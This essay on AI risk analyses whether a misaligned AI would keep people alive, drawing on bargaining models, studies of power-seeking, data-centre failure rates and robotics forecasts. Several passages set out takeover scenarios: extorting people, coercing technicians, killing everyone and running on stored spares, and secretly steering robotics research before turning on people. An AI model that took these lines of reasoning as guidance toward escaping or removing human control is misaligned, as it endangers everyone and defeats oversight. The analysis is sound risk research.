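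One proposal would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might then sell people a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Each contract would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would gain from it. Over many years, the expected gains from trade could exceed anything either side could win by force.

Suppose future trade raises the value of mutual peace in the table from 3 to 10. Staying peaceful is now the best response to a peaceful partner. It is still better to attack a partner that is about to attack, so trade doesn't rule out war. But each side does better to stay peaceful if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than about 14 per cent.

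These rights might also make punishment more effective. A court can fine an AI that owns property, and an AI with profitable contracts has something to lose by breaking the law. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems must have private rights before the law can impose duties on them, though they accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen.

The main difficulty is that trade can shift the balance of power as well as keep the peace. An AI that earned computing power by selling cures could use it to become stronger, so a series of fair contracts might produce the sudden shift in power that makes people fear the future. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage will give people something to sell for longer than most expect. But their argument, like Hall's, requires that the AI gain more from trading with people than from taking what they have.

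The model also treats humanity as a single player. A company might want to honour its contracts with an AI while a government wanted to shut the AI down, and an AI that expected either to attack might consider it unsafe to trade with the other. Trade between countries is also an imperfect precedent. Salib and Goldstein suggest trade may explain why countries that depend on each other economically fight less often, but Britain and Germany were major trading partners before they went to war in 1914.

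### When we can predict that an AI will seek power

These models assume an AI whose goals conflict with people's. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) instead asks what we can predict about an agent when we know nothing about its final goals. He assumes that its goals are random, with every outcome equally likely to be the one it values most, and that it always picks the option with the highest expected utility. By his definition, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or outcome probabilities.

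Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. If the first option widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Money and electricity might come close to widening an agent's possibilities this much.

Most real choices, however, involve giving something up. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two kinds of power. One lets it rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to a half, leaving each of the rest at a sixth. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first power, because ruling out the bad outcome guarantees it one it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives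 it a one-in-two chance of that outcome, whereas ruling out another would give it only one in three.

We therefore can't say which option is more attractive without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power avoids this problem. To calculate a single score such as POWER for every situation, we must assume how likely each goal is, and the prediction depends on that assumption.

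The problem largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal is easier to achieve from that position, so most agents would be tempted to seek it, unless they could already expect to do very well without it or would lose too much in the attempt. In Shulman's comparison, the first exception corresponds to a high c, and the second to a victory that is unlikely or involves heavy losses.

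Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may tell us relatively little about what AI systems will do in a world of many competing powers. Seeking power in such a world is risky and means giving up other things, as it does for people who would rather have a quiet private life. His result therefore weakens the case for expecting conflict between roughly equal powers, but it isn't a reason to expect cooperation, because an agent that doesn't seek power may also have no interest in helping anyone.

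An agent could also gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way. An AI and its technicians might both gain from a more reliable power station, but they could not both have the final say over who used the electricity.

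### Forcing people to work

Ngo objected to Neyer that an AI that needed people's labour might enslave them instead of cooperating with them. Whether enslaving them would benefit the AI depends on the kind of work.

Suppose a free technician's work is worth 100 to an AI, which pays a wage of 60 and keeps 40. If the AI enslaves the technician, it might pay 20 for food and shelter and 15 for guards. For simple work such as carrying parts, output might fall only to 90, so the AI would keep 55, more than it kept by paying a wage. If the work is finding unexpected faults, a resentful technician might produce only 50, and the AI would keep 15. Even if guards cost nothing, it would keep only 30, still less than it kept by paying a wage. To make coercion more profitable than a wage for this work, the AI would have to get better at judging the repairs, and an AI that could do that might not be far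 from doing them itself.

Neyer replied to Ngo that the AI would also have to deal with attacks from people who were still free. As in a war, how much these attacks would harm the AI depends on its power relative to theirs.

The bargaining model counts any division of resources without fighting as peace, which makes extortion easy to miss. If people surrendered 98 per cent of their resources to avoid a war in which they would probably lose everything, they would be better off than if they had fought, but much worse off than if the AI had never threatened them. This is extortion rather than cooperation, even though both sides prefer it to war.

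At present, companies have coercive power over AI systems because they own them and can switch them off. Goldstein thinks that if states used advanced AI systems as slaves, those systems would have a powerful incentive to start a civil war. He recommends granting them some political and legal rights within human states, so that they identify with those states rather than with a government of their own.

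### Partnerships between species

Some writers look to biology for evidence that very unequal partners can live together. In Bostrom's fable, sparrows plan to raise an owl to help and protect them, without first working out how to tame it. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* accepts that people's relationship with AI might turn out as badly as the fable suggests, but points out that many other comparisons are possible, such as mutualism, in which each species provides something the other needs. Human gut bacteria, for example, help digest food and get a place to live. People are vastly more powerful than the bacteria but don't want to get rid of them.

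The mutualism between humans and gut bacteria shows that a large difference in power doesn't always lead to conflict. But mutualism often involves species that pose no threat to each other, whereas people can switch an AI off or build a rival to it. Gut bacteria also don't plan, so they can't break a bargain when their prospects improve. Mutualism lasts as long as natural selection favours it, and neither partner can look for a replacement that needs fewer resources, as an AI could.

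Mutualism can also include coercion. Some ants protect aphids from predators and feed on the sugary liquid that the aphids produce. Both species benefit, but the ants sometimes bite off the aphids' wings to stop them from leaving.

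## How long an AI would need people to maintain its hardware

An AI may need human technicians only until machines can do the same work, whereas ants keep needing aphids because they can't make the aphids' sugary liquid themselves. If machines take fifty years to replace the technicians, the AI has a reason to keep much of the human economy running until then, but if they take two, people have little time to turn the AI's need for them into a lasting arrangement.

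### Neyer's experience at Google

Neyer's work on the reliability of Google's data centres led him to think that most adults, including most who work in technology, underestimate how often computers break and how many people it takes to keep them running. He gave the example of reseating an optical cable, which means unplugging it and plugging it back in. A technician does this in moments, but Neyer wrote that getting a robot to do it reliably is "really, really hard". If the cable is broken, somebody must supply a new one, and every spare part depends on a chain of mines, factories and shipping firms in many countries.

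He accepted that an advanced AI could solve these problems, but doubted that doing so would be worth the resources. A person runs on about 90 watts, heals without outside repair, and can both unplug a cable and debug a neural network. Robots need scarcer materials and would use power that the AI could otherwise put toward its own goals.

Hobson replied that relying on people takes more resources than it seems to. He estimated that plants capture sunlight about a tenth as efficiently as solar panels, so the land that feeds a 90-watt person could supply a machine with about 900 watts. People also take years to train, and they make trouble if an AI treats them badly. He added that a robot could take ten times as long as a person on each job and still be good enough for a patient AI. This last point is the strongest, because an AI that feared being switched off might accept slow, expensive robots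 to remove that danger. However, it would first need robots that could do the work.

The Future Fund estimated a 15 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe if somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) by 2070. It defined the catastrophe as humanity dying out or losing most of its potential because it lost control of AGI. Neyer's argument in *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals* led him to think 5 per cent was more realistic.

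He didn't calculate this figure, and it requires great confidence in his argument. He believed that nobody could solve the problem of giving an AI the right goals, and that the risk was probably above 15 per cent if an AI had no reason of its own to keep people. If the risk were 50 per cent when he is wrong about the AI's reasons and zero when he is right, he would have to be 90 per cent sure he was right to arrive at 5 per cent. The Future Fund's question also set no date by which the catastrophe had to happen, so a delay would lower the risk only if people used the extra time to make themselves safer.

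Neyer proposed treating a sealed, fully automated data centre as a warning sign if it could keep itself running without the world's supply chains, taking in only discarded consumer electronics. Until one exists, he suggested tracking how often people have to step in to keep data centres, long-distance optical networks and power plants working.

### What the failure rates imply

Some of the most detailed public figures come from Meta's training of the language model Llama 3 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing in AI. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and the GPUs' memory caused 72. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported an estimate that about 9 per cent of GPUs would fail each year at this rate.

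If an AI lost 9 per cent of its remaining processors every year and nobody replaced them, about 39 per cent (0.91¹⁰) would still work after ten years. An AI that could manage with that many would have a decade to build robots, which supports the view that an AI could do without people.

The AI may lose processors even more slowly than this, because some interruptions leave the processor working. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures that need a reset, repair or replacement from those after which training can resume on the same hardware. It cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7 per cent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarts could resolve 73 per cent. If we apply these proportions to the 9 per cent, the yearly loss falls to about 7 or 2.4 per cent, and the share of processors working after ten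 years rises to 48 or 78 per cent.

But a processor also depends on the other parts of its machine. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs machines that each contain over 100 replaceable units. A typical H100 machine has eight GPUs, and when one component fails, the whole machine stops. If each GPU has a 9 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance that all eight last a year is only 47 per cent, and the chance that they all last ten years is about one in 1,900. Even at 2.4 per cent, only 14 per cent of machines would still have eight working GPUs after ten years. An AI could try to keep using the healthy processors in a damaged machine, but not if the fault was in the motherboard or the power supply.

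The ten-year figures are not very reliable. Meta's training run lasted 54 days, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) covers 11 months, and *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of data. None of these records shows how processors behave in their tenth year. Failure rates also vary over time, by a factor of seven in a 16,000-GPU cluster cited in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025).

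### Could spare parts bridge the gap?

A reader of Neyer's prize essay argued that an AI could kill everyone and run on spare parts until it had its own factories. To keep a cluster going for a decade without maintenance, it could leave many of its disk drives switched off as spares and store more copies of its data. It could also keep spare processors. If it needed 1,000 running and lost 9 per cent a year, it would use up about 900 spares in ten years, assuming that spares don't age while switched off. It would need the spares installed and wired up in advance so that software alone could switch them on. An AI that controlled several large data centres could spare that many processors.

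The reader added that silicon chips, the hardest parts to manufacture, are less likely to fail than fans, capacitors and spinning disks. Meta's figures don't fit this claim well, since faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions while network switches and cables caused only 35. But many of those GPUs may have worked again after a restart, and the 54-day run was too short for many fans to wear out.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* considers a cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 machines, where 20 machines fail every hour. If replacing a machine takes a day, 480 spares are enough to keep training going, as long as somebody keeps replenishing them. Without new machines, the spares would last 24 hours, or about four days if restarts could fix 73 per cent of the failures. Cui similarly found that operators would need between 5 and 20 per cent more capacity to absorb GPU failures,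 which is modest because technicians return the broken machines to service.

The case for spares is weaker still for everything outside the computer. Suppose an AI needs ten services, including electricity, cooling water and a network connection, and each has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year unattended. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten last the year is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. This supports Neyer's argument, because losing any one service could stop the AI however many processors it had left.

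We can replace the 90 per cent with measured failure rates, although these are for equipment rather than whole services. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that 0.051 per cent of its rack switches crashed or had critical errors each month. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures requiring vendor repair. The table gives the chance that ten essential services would all last a year if each failed at one of these rates.

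| Failure rate of each service | Chance that all ten last a year |
|---|---|
| 0.051% a month (Alibaba's switches) | 94% |
| 2% a month (IBM's lower figure) | 9% |
| 5% a month (IBM's higher figure) | 0.2% |

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on which equipment we take as typical. A power station left without staff or fuel deliveries would presumably fail sooner than a network switch.

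Backups could plausibly carry a well-prepared AI through a maintenance gap of a year or two, but for a gap of ten years it would need something that could carry out repairs. If the AI had two independent versions of each of ten services, and each version had a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year, the chance of keeping all ten services for the year would be 90 per cent, compared with 35 per cent with one version of each. Over ten years without repairs, the chance with two versions would fall to about 0.4 per cent. To get back above 90 per cent, the AI would need eleven versions of every service, such as eleven power stations, with no shared weakness.

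### Automatic recovery and physical repair

Data centre operators use "recovery" to mean getting a job running again, whether or not anyone has repaired the machine, so reports of automation can make people seem less necessary than they are. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform that ran AI training on about 1,700 to 2,100 processors. Between March and July 2025, the share of hardware failures that it resolved without human intervention rose from 43 to 98 per cent, but the time needed to repair a machine still depended mainly on when an outside company could service the processors.

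In *Resiliency at Scale*, Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues (2024) report something similar at Google. Their supercomputer connects 4,096 chips through optical switches, which turn tiny mirrors to reroute light. When a machine fails, software leaves out its group of 64 chips and builds the network from healthy groups. The system was available 99.98 per cent of the time. Meanwhile, the faulty hardware went through a repair process that combined automatic diagnosis with technicians' help where necessary.

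Google has since automated more of the diagnosis. In the system that Wen and colleagues describe, a machine that shows signs of trouble goes offline for hours of stress tests. An AI model then estimates which components are faulty, and the system tells a technician what to do. The technician might reseat a faulty processor, then replace it if that doesn't work, and finally replace the motherboard. The tests start again after each repair, and expert technicians take over if several repairs fail.

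Wen and colleagues randomly assigned machines to either this system or Google's older one, which used hundreds of handwritten rules. The new system reduced the average repair time by about 18 per cent for H100 machines and 16 per cent for machines with Google's own chips. The H100 figure is fairly uncertain because it comes from a trial of only 225 repairs. The new system could diagnose 94 per cent of the H100 cases automatically, compared with 83 per cent for the old one.

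Machines have taken over much of the diagnosis in repairs, which changes Neyer's argument. People still do the physical work, and reseating a component, the sort of task Neyer said robots found very hard, resolves many of the failures. But a technician who only follows instructions needs less skill and has less power than one who finds the fault. An AI that made its own diagnoses would therefore lose less by threatening technicians instead of paying them.

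Robots in data centres have mostly done simpler work. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023) describes one that inspected equipment but did not repair it. The robot patrolled a room of 140 racks with ordinary and heat-sensitive cameras, which it could raise to 2.4 metres. Google Cloud's *Agile AI architectures* said the industry still needed standards for the mechanical and electronic systems that would build and maintain future data centres. Outside data centres, *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026) notes that field technicians repair the fibre and replace faulty modules in optical networks, one of the three kinds of infrastructure that Neyer suggested watching.

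Robots can do delicate optical work, though. *A Framework for Closed-Loop Robotic Assembly, Alignment and Self-Recovery* (2026) reports that a robot built a laser cavity on a laboratory table from randomly scattered components, aligned the parts and restored the alignment after disturbances, all without human help. Such work normally takes considerable expertise. Yet the parts were in specially printed housings on a single table. A data centre has thousands of cables packed closely together, and a robot that knocked the wrong one loose would cause another failure. The experiment makes precision seem less likely to be the lasting obstacle, but it doesn't show how soon robots will cope with crowded, varied surroundings.

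### The rest of the supply chain

A robot that could reseat every cable in a data centre would still need somebody to make the cables. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that control enough mines, factories and robots to keep growing in number without any human labour, physical or mental. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagree about when this might happen. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

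Cotra and Lee agree that companies already make humanoid robots (thousands or tens of thousands, as Cotra understands it) and that these are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the robots mainly lack good enough minds, which general progress in AI could supply quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it. A human body can work for decades, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week would cost too much to be worth using.

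Lee's examples show how slowly a working machine can spread. In about 2020 he visited a company whose robots delivered lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. The robots seemed ready to appear everywhere, but six years later they were still far from common, although the company had grown. The driverless taxi company Waymo needed years to get from handling 99 per cent of situations correctly to being reliable enough, and it will need more years to build its fleet. Lee therefore expects companies to buy specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and to employ people for the rest. He thinks robots and people would remain complements for a long time, so automation could make an AI richer while it still depended on people.

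Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the semiconductor industry if its machines and textbooks survived but all its employees vanished, because thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems to do this work because it is so profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could rediscover the rest by reading and experimenting. Lee doubts that it would be so profitable, because he expects that most of the routine work in these factories is already automated and that the remaining workers are there for when something breaks.

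Cotra proposes mapping how much of the work at the chipmaker TSMC and in power production still needs people, then tracking how that changes. Without such a map, her forecast and Lee's both rest largely on judgement. The forecasts also cover more than Neyer's warning sign, because a sealed data centre that relied on old electronics might keep itself running without being able to grow. Such a data centre could therefore appear years before self-sufficient AI.

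Several readers who replied to Neyer thought a superintelligence could do without robots entirely, by building microscopic machines that repaired things or engineering an organism that did maintenance better than people do. Hobson imagined an AI made of microscopic machines, with so many backups that its chance of breaking down was about 10⁻⁴⁰. Cotra also takes this route seriously, and can imagine an AI directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produced something small, partly biological and able to copy itself. Lee grants that enough intelligent AI systems would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. Living cells show that self-repairing machinery is possible, but not how quickly an AI could design its own. Until it had done so, it would need a working laboratory and somebody to run the experiments.

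### Needing fewer people

Ngo's main objection to Neyer is that an AI could gradually automate people's work away. This wouldn't require a sudden breakthrough, and automation tends to happen anyway as machines become cheaper than workers. Automation also reduces people's power over decisions about the future, which suits an AI whose goals conflict with theirs.

Neyer conceded that this was likely, but replied that replacing humanity would take a long time and might not be so bad. He imagined an AI finding that improving human bodies over a hundred years would take the fewest resources and carry the least risk. People would become partly mechanical but keep what mattered about being human. One reader asked why the AI would replace people with better versions of themselves when it could use robots that simply obeyed it. Neyer's argument doesn't provide a reason, since it gives an AI grounds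 to preserve only what makes people good at maintenance.

An AI may also come to need fewer people long before it needs none. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, which is less than 1 per cent of humanity unless the number exceeds about 80 million. These workers depend on many other people, but as an AI needed fewer workers, it would have a growing incentive to find out which people it could do without.

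Cotra suggests a halfway stage, in which people with cameras on their heads and earpieces in their ears do whatever physical jobs an AI tells them to. The AI would supply the knowledge, so it would not need trained chip engineers. She thinks thousands of people might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee believes it would take many more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1 per cent of tasks that its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. But he agrees that such a society could exist a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people were willing to live that way.

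Most people would lose the protection Neyer describes during this halfway stage, before an AI became fully self-sufficient. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers in many countries would have to keep much of the world economy going. If it needed only a few thousand, it might coerce them or find enough volunteers, as Cotra points out. The sealed data centre could therefore be a late warning, because an AI might already have no need for almost anyone except a small crew to change the parts.

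### How long the dependence might last

On fast assumptions, AI could maintain and reproduce itself in about ten years, or sooner if a superintelligence soon develops the microscopic machines that Hobson imagined. On cautious assumptions, this would take fifty years or more. Present evidence from data centres fits either forecast. Within a few years, software has become able to diagnose broken machines and route around them, as Cotra would expect, but technicians still do the repairs, as Lee would expect.

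These periods start now, but the need for maintenance restrains an AI only once it could otherwise defeat people. Suppose an AI with that much power appears in five years. It would depend on people for another five years if Cotra's ten-year date is right, and for another forty-five if Lee's median is right. But if the AI appeared in twelve years and robots could run the supply chain after ten, it would never depend on people for maintenance. This need would therefore protect people least if AI progressed slowly and robotics quickly.

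An AI could also try to shorten the time it needs people. The reader who proposed living on spare parts suggested it might subtly nudge people towards robotics research. Hobson imagined it posing as the chief executive of a small robot company who always worked remotely. It could then have self-copying robots somewhere nobody would look, and turn against people only when it no longer needed them.

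Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, production doubles annually and none of the robots wear out. The total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. If an AI's help with design and investment made production triple each year instead, the total would pass that mark in the tenth. By this rough calculation, the AI's help would save four years, which is useful but not transformative. Lee would object that the count should not begin until somebody has built a robot good enough to mass-produce. An AI that was good at engineering might save more time at that earlier stage, by designing better hands and longer-lasting motors. It could do less about the years that companies spend building factories and waiting for regulators to approve their machines.

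An AI that wanted to maintain its hardware without people would hardly need to deceive anyone. Companies already want robots that can do more kinds of work, and Cotra expects demand for chips to put heavy pressure on manufacturers to automate. An AI that openly helped these companies would be cooperating in the ordinary sense, since they would earn money and the AI would get better maintenance. Nobody could tell from the outside whether it also wanted to stop depending on people.

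## Whether an unpredictable world makes people an asset or a hazard to an AI

An AI whose robots did all its repairs might still want to keep people alive in case something happened that it hadn't prepared for. Neyer makes this case in *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, arguing that nobody can perfectly predict a chaotic system beyond a certain point in the future, so no plan can guarantee an AI's survival. Because people and machines face very different risks, an AI could keep people as a hedge, much as an investor buys shares in companies that are unlikely to fail together.

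However, people are themselves hard to predict. An AI that worried about the unexpected might see them as one of its main sources.

### How far ahead an agent can see

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives pinball as an example. If the ball bounces more than a few times before returning to the flippers, no player, however intelligent, can plan the next shot, because each bounce magnifies any error in the estimate of the ball's starting position.

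Let δ be the error in an agent's first measurement and λ the rate at which errors grow. After a time t, the error is roughly δe^(λt). If Δ is the largest error the agent can tolerate, its predictions stop being useful when δe^(λT) = Δ. Solving for T gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors in some system double every day, so that λ is about 0.69 per day. An agent whose first measurement is a thousand times more accurate than its forecast needs to be can predict about ten days ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Making its sensors a thousand times more accurate adds only another ten days. The same improvement adds about 6.9/λ to the horizon of any such system, because ln 1,000 is about 6.9. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* therefore treats λ as the main influence on the horizon and describes the effect of the initial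 error as logarithmically weak. A superintelligence with far better instruments than ours could predict a chaotic system only a little further ahead than we can.

The formula is only a rough guide, because λ is an average and errors grow faster at some times than at others. It can also fail completely in turbulence, where large eddies contain smaller ones and an error has to spread between them. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* points out that the horizon of such a system may be unrelated to λ. The world economy also has many parts that change at different speeds, so we can't use the formula to calculate how far ahead an AI could foresee its supply of processors.

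### The Moon and the weather

Neyer gives the position of the Moon 3,000 years from now as an example of something too hard to predict. He points out that no general formula describes how three bodies move under each other's gravity, so we can only approximate their motion, and the approximation gets worse with time.

Astronomers' approximations are nevertheless very good. Folkner, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *The Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE430 and DE431*, describe tables of the positions of the Moon and planets, one of which runs to the year 17,191. They know the Moon's present orbit to within a metre. They are less sure how strongly the tides affect its speed, so the uncertainty in its position along its orbit is 28 metres times the square of the number of centuries. After 30 centuries, that is 28 × 30² metres, or about 25 kilometres, which is less than 1 per cent of the Moon's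 diameter of about 3,500 kilometres.

Folkner and colleagues warn that other errors could matter over thousands of years, so 25 kilometres is not a complete estimate of the error. But the error from the tides grows with the square of time, which is much slower than exponential growth. The longer of the new tables in *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441* (Park, Folkner and colleagues, 2021) again runs to the year 17,191, which shows how far ahead careful calculation can predict the Moon's position.

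The weather is a better example for Neyer's purpose. AI Impacts says it can be predicted at most about ten days ahead, and that hurricanes and droughts are similarly hard to foresee. Turbulence in the sun's atmosphere causes solar storms, which can damage power grids. An AI could not predict whether a storm will hit one of its power stations on a particular day thirty years from now.

This saves Neyer's claim that no plan can guarantee survival, but an agent doesn't need to know the date of a storm to prepare for it. Weather records show roughly how often bad storms come, so an AI could build its power stations to withstand them. It could also keep adjusting its plans. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, although they would have to make daily adjustments as new errors built up. Similarly, an AI that inspected its power stations every week would need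 to predict only far enough ahead to make the next repair.

The case for keeping people as a hedge is strongest for events that an AI can neither predict nor correct for afterwards. It has no useful records of a kind of disaster that has never happened, and it can't correct a fault that stops it from thinking. Such events may be rare, but an agent that intends to last thousands of years has a long time in which to meet one.

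### People as a source of uncertainty

AI Impacts suggests that the human brain may be chaotic too. In chaotic networks of neurons, errors typically grow substantially in less than a second, so even an extremely accurate copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. Much of what people do is still predictable. A technician who has arrived at nine every morning for twenty years will probably do so tomorrow, but an AI might be unable to foresee whether she will decide to switch it off that day.

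One of Neyer's critics drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that because the future is hard to predict, an AI would be safest if it eliminated any unpredictable parts of the world that might try to kill it. If billions of people were gone, the AI wouldn't need to predict what they would do.

Neyer replied that the problem would remain if we replaced the people with rocks. This is true of the general problem, since storms and worn-out parts would still threaten an AI after everyone had died. But people, unlike rocks, can look for an AI's weaknesses and build rivals to it. If an AI estimates that, over a decade, storms have a 3 per cent chance of destroying it and people a 5 per cent chance, it still gains by removing the people, even though it can do nothing about the storms.

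Neyer gives a better reply in a comment under his first essay, arguing that human unpredictability is "even more reason to just leave us be". He doesn't develop the point, but a plan to eliminate people depends heavily on predicting how they will respond. Some might shut down power stations or destroy data centres, and others might hide and fight back years later. An AI that leaves people to their ordinary work has to predict much less about them, because they are mostly not trying to surprise it.

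An AI might also find people harder to manipulate than some writers expect, because it could not simulate someone exactly, try thousands of arguments on the simulation and pick the one that worked. AI Impacts thinks the best models of people may be rules of thumb, like those we use on each other. This would make it riskier for an AI to rely on tricking people, but persuasion would still be possible, just as an advertiser can sell a product to a million customers without knowing what any one of them will do.

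Confining people would avoid some of these difficulties. A guard doesn't need to know what a prisoner is thinking if the door is locked, and an AI that controlled people's food, tools and communications would have fewer human actions to anticipate. But it would first have to confine them, and they would probably resist that almost as much as an attempt to kill them.

### Two biases that can conflict

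These arguments depend on guesses about particular dangers. Gallow's approach in *Instrumental Divergence* is more general. Like Tarsney, he imagines a rational agent with random desires and looks for kinds of choice it would favour anyway.

In a choice between two options, he finds no bias at all. Whatever the options are, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. With three or more options, an agent is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Gallow measures this by the magnitude of an option's probabilities:

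‖P‖ = √(P(W₁)² + P(W₂)² + …)

Here P(W₁) is the probability that the option leads to outcome W₁, and so on. An option with one certain outcome has a magnitude of 1, a fair coin toss between two outcomes about 0.71, and a gamble among four equally likely outcomes 0.5.

The bias arises because the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its possible outcomes. Suppose we give every outcome a random score from the same bell curve. An average of several scores tends to be nearer the middle than a single score, so a gamble is less likely than a guaranteed outcome to be the best or worst option. The bias is real but small. If one option has a guaranteed outcome and two others are coin tosses, the agent chooses the guaranteed one about 37 per cent of the time and each of the others about 32 per cent.

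Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. In his example, an agent sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes and random desires, the first has a one-in-ten chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent waits 90 per cent of the time. This bias can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Suppose an agent can either choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Gallow shows that if the agent has random desires and sticks to the plan it makes, it is much more likely to play than to choose safety at once, because most of its possible plans begin with playing.

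Both biases are hard to apply to people. A world without people might be more predictable, but Gallow notes that trying to eliminate them could leave a great deal to chance, because the outcome would depend on how they responded. Without people, an AI might have more choices because nobody could switch it off, or fewer because it would have fewer other agents to deal with.

The two biases can also conflict. Suppose removing people leads to one certain future, while keeping them lets the AI choose later between two plans for living alongside them, each a gamble among four equally likely futures. The bias against chance favours removing people, while the bias towards later choices favours keeping them. With random scores as before, the AI removes people about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a third if the two plans had certain outcomes. People's unpredictability therefore makes removal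 more likely here, but the AI still keeps them more often than not because doing so gives it an extra choice.

The numbers change if removing people leaves more choices open. Suppose the AI has three possible plans if it removes people and two if it keeps them, all with certain outcomes. Its favourite is then equally likely to be any of the five, so it removes people 60 per cent of the time. Which example is closer to reality depends on what an AI could do with people that it couldn't do without them. One advantage of keeping people is that the AI can usually still remove them later, whereas killing everyone is irreversible. This advantage disappears if waiting allows people to switch the AI off or build a rival.

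One critic objected that Gallow's results for single choices have little to do with instrumental convergence, which is about getting into a better position for later, and that none of his models includes an action like gathering resources. His results about later choices partly meet this objection, but they still describe very simple games.

Gallow's agent, whose desires are random, has some preference about everything, including whether people exist and how its goals come about, whereas an indifferent AI may care only about the result, such as how many digits of pi it calculates. Gallow shows that if an agent that cares only about results can bring about any of them with certainty, no gamble can be better for it than every certain option. An AI that powerful would have no use for people's unpredictability. A physical agent that might break down has no certain options, so it matters which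 risks people add and which they reduce.

### What people are worth as insurance

Suppose an AI's own repair system has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given decade, and the AI will never run again if nobody else can repair it. If people are an independent backup that also fails 10 per cent of the time, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Keeping people therefore lowers the risk by 9 percentage points. This is worthwhile for the AI as long as people add a risk of less than about 9 per cent themselves, for example by destroying it or replacing it with an AI that has different goals.

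The benefit falls quickly if the AI builds more independent repair systems for itself:

| Repair systems of its own | Risk per decade without people | Risk per decade with people | Benefit of keeping people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| Two | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 points |
| Three | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.09 points |

An AI with two repair systems would do better without people if people added even a 1 per cent risk per decade. People could therefore lose most of their value as insurance long before those systems were perfect.

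The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that failures are independent. An AI that designed both of its repair systems might have made the same mistake in each. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance per decade of a fault that disables everything the AI has built but doesn't harm people. With two systems, the AI's risk is then about 3 per cent without people and 0.3 per cent with them, so people reduce it by about 2.7 percentage points. However many systems of the same kind the AI adds, this benefit never falls below 1.8 points, because people can repair the shared fault nine times out of ten. This is the best version of Neyer's argument from diversity. It gives the AI a reason to keep something very unlike itself, and people are the only other general intelligence that already exists.

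People's independence could also decline. If they came to rely on the AI to run their farms and power grids, a fault that stopped the AI might leave them unable to help. In the example with one repair system, suppose half of that system's failures also disable people, and people still fail 10 per cent of the time otherwise. The benefit of keeping them falls from 9 percentage points to 4.5. An AI that wanted a reliable backup would therefore have reason to let people keep their own power supplies and practise repairing machines without its help.

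People would also have to want the AI back. If it had treated them badly, they might leave it switched off, or restart it only after changing its goals. If the chance of an unchanged restart were only 50%, the benefit in the example with one repair system would again fall to 4.5 points. The AI couldn't rely on threats, because it couldn't carry them out after it stopped working. Another machine could threaten people on its behalf, but only if that machine survived the fault. An AI that relied on people as insurance would therefore have a reason to earn their goodwill, which it might not have if it relied only on their daily labour.

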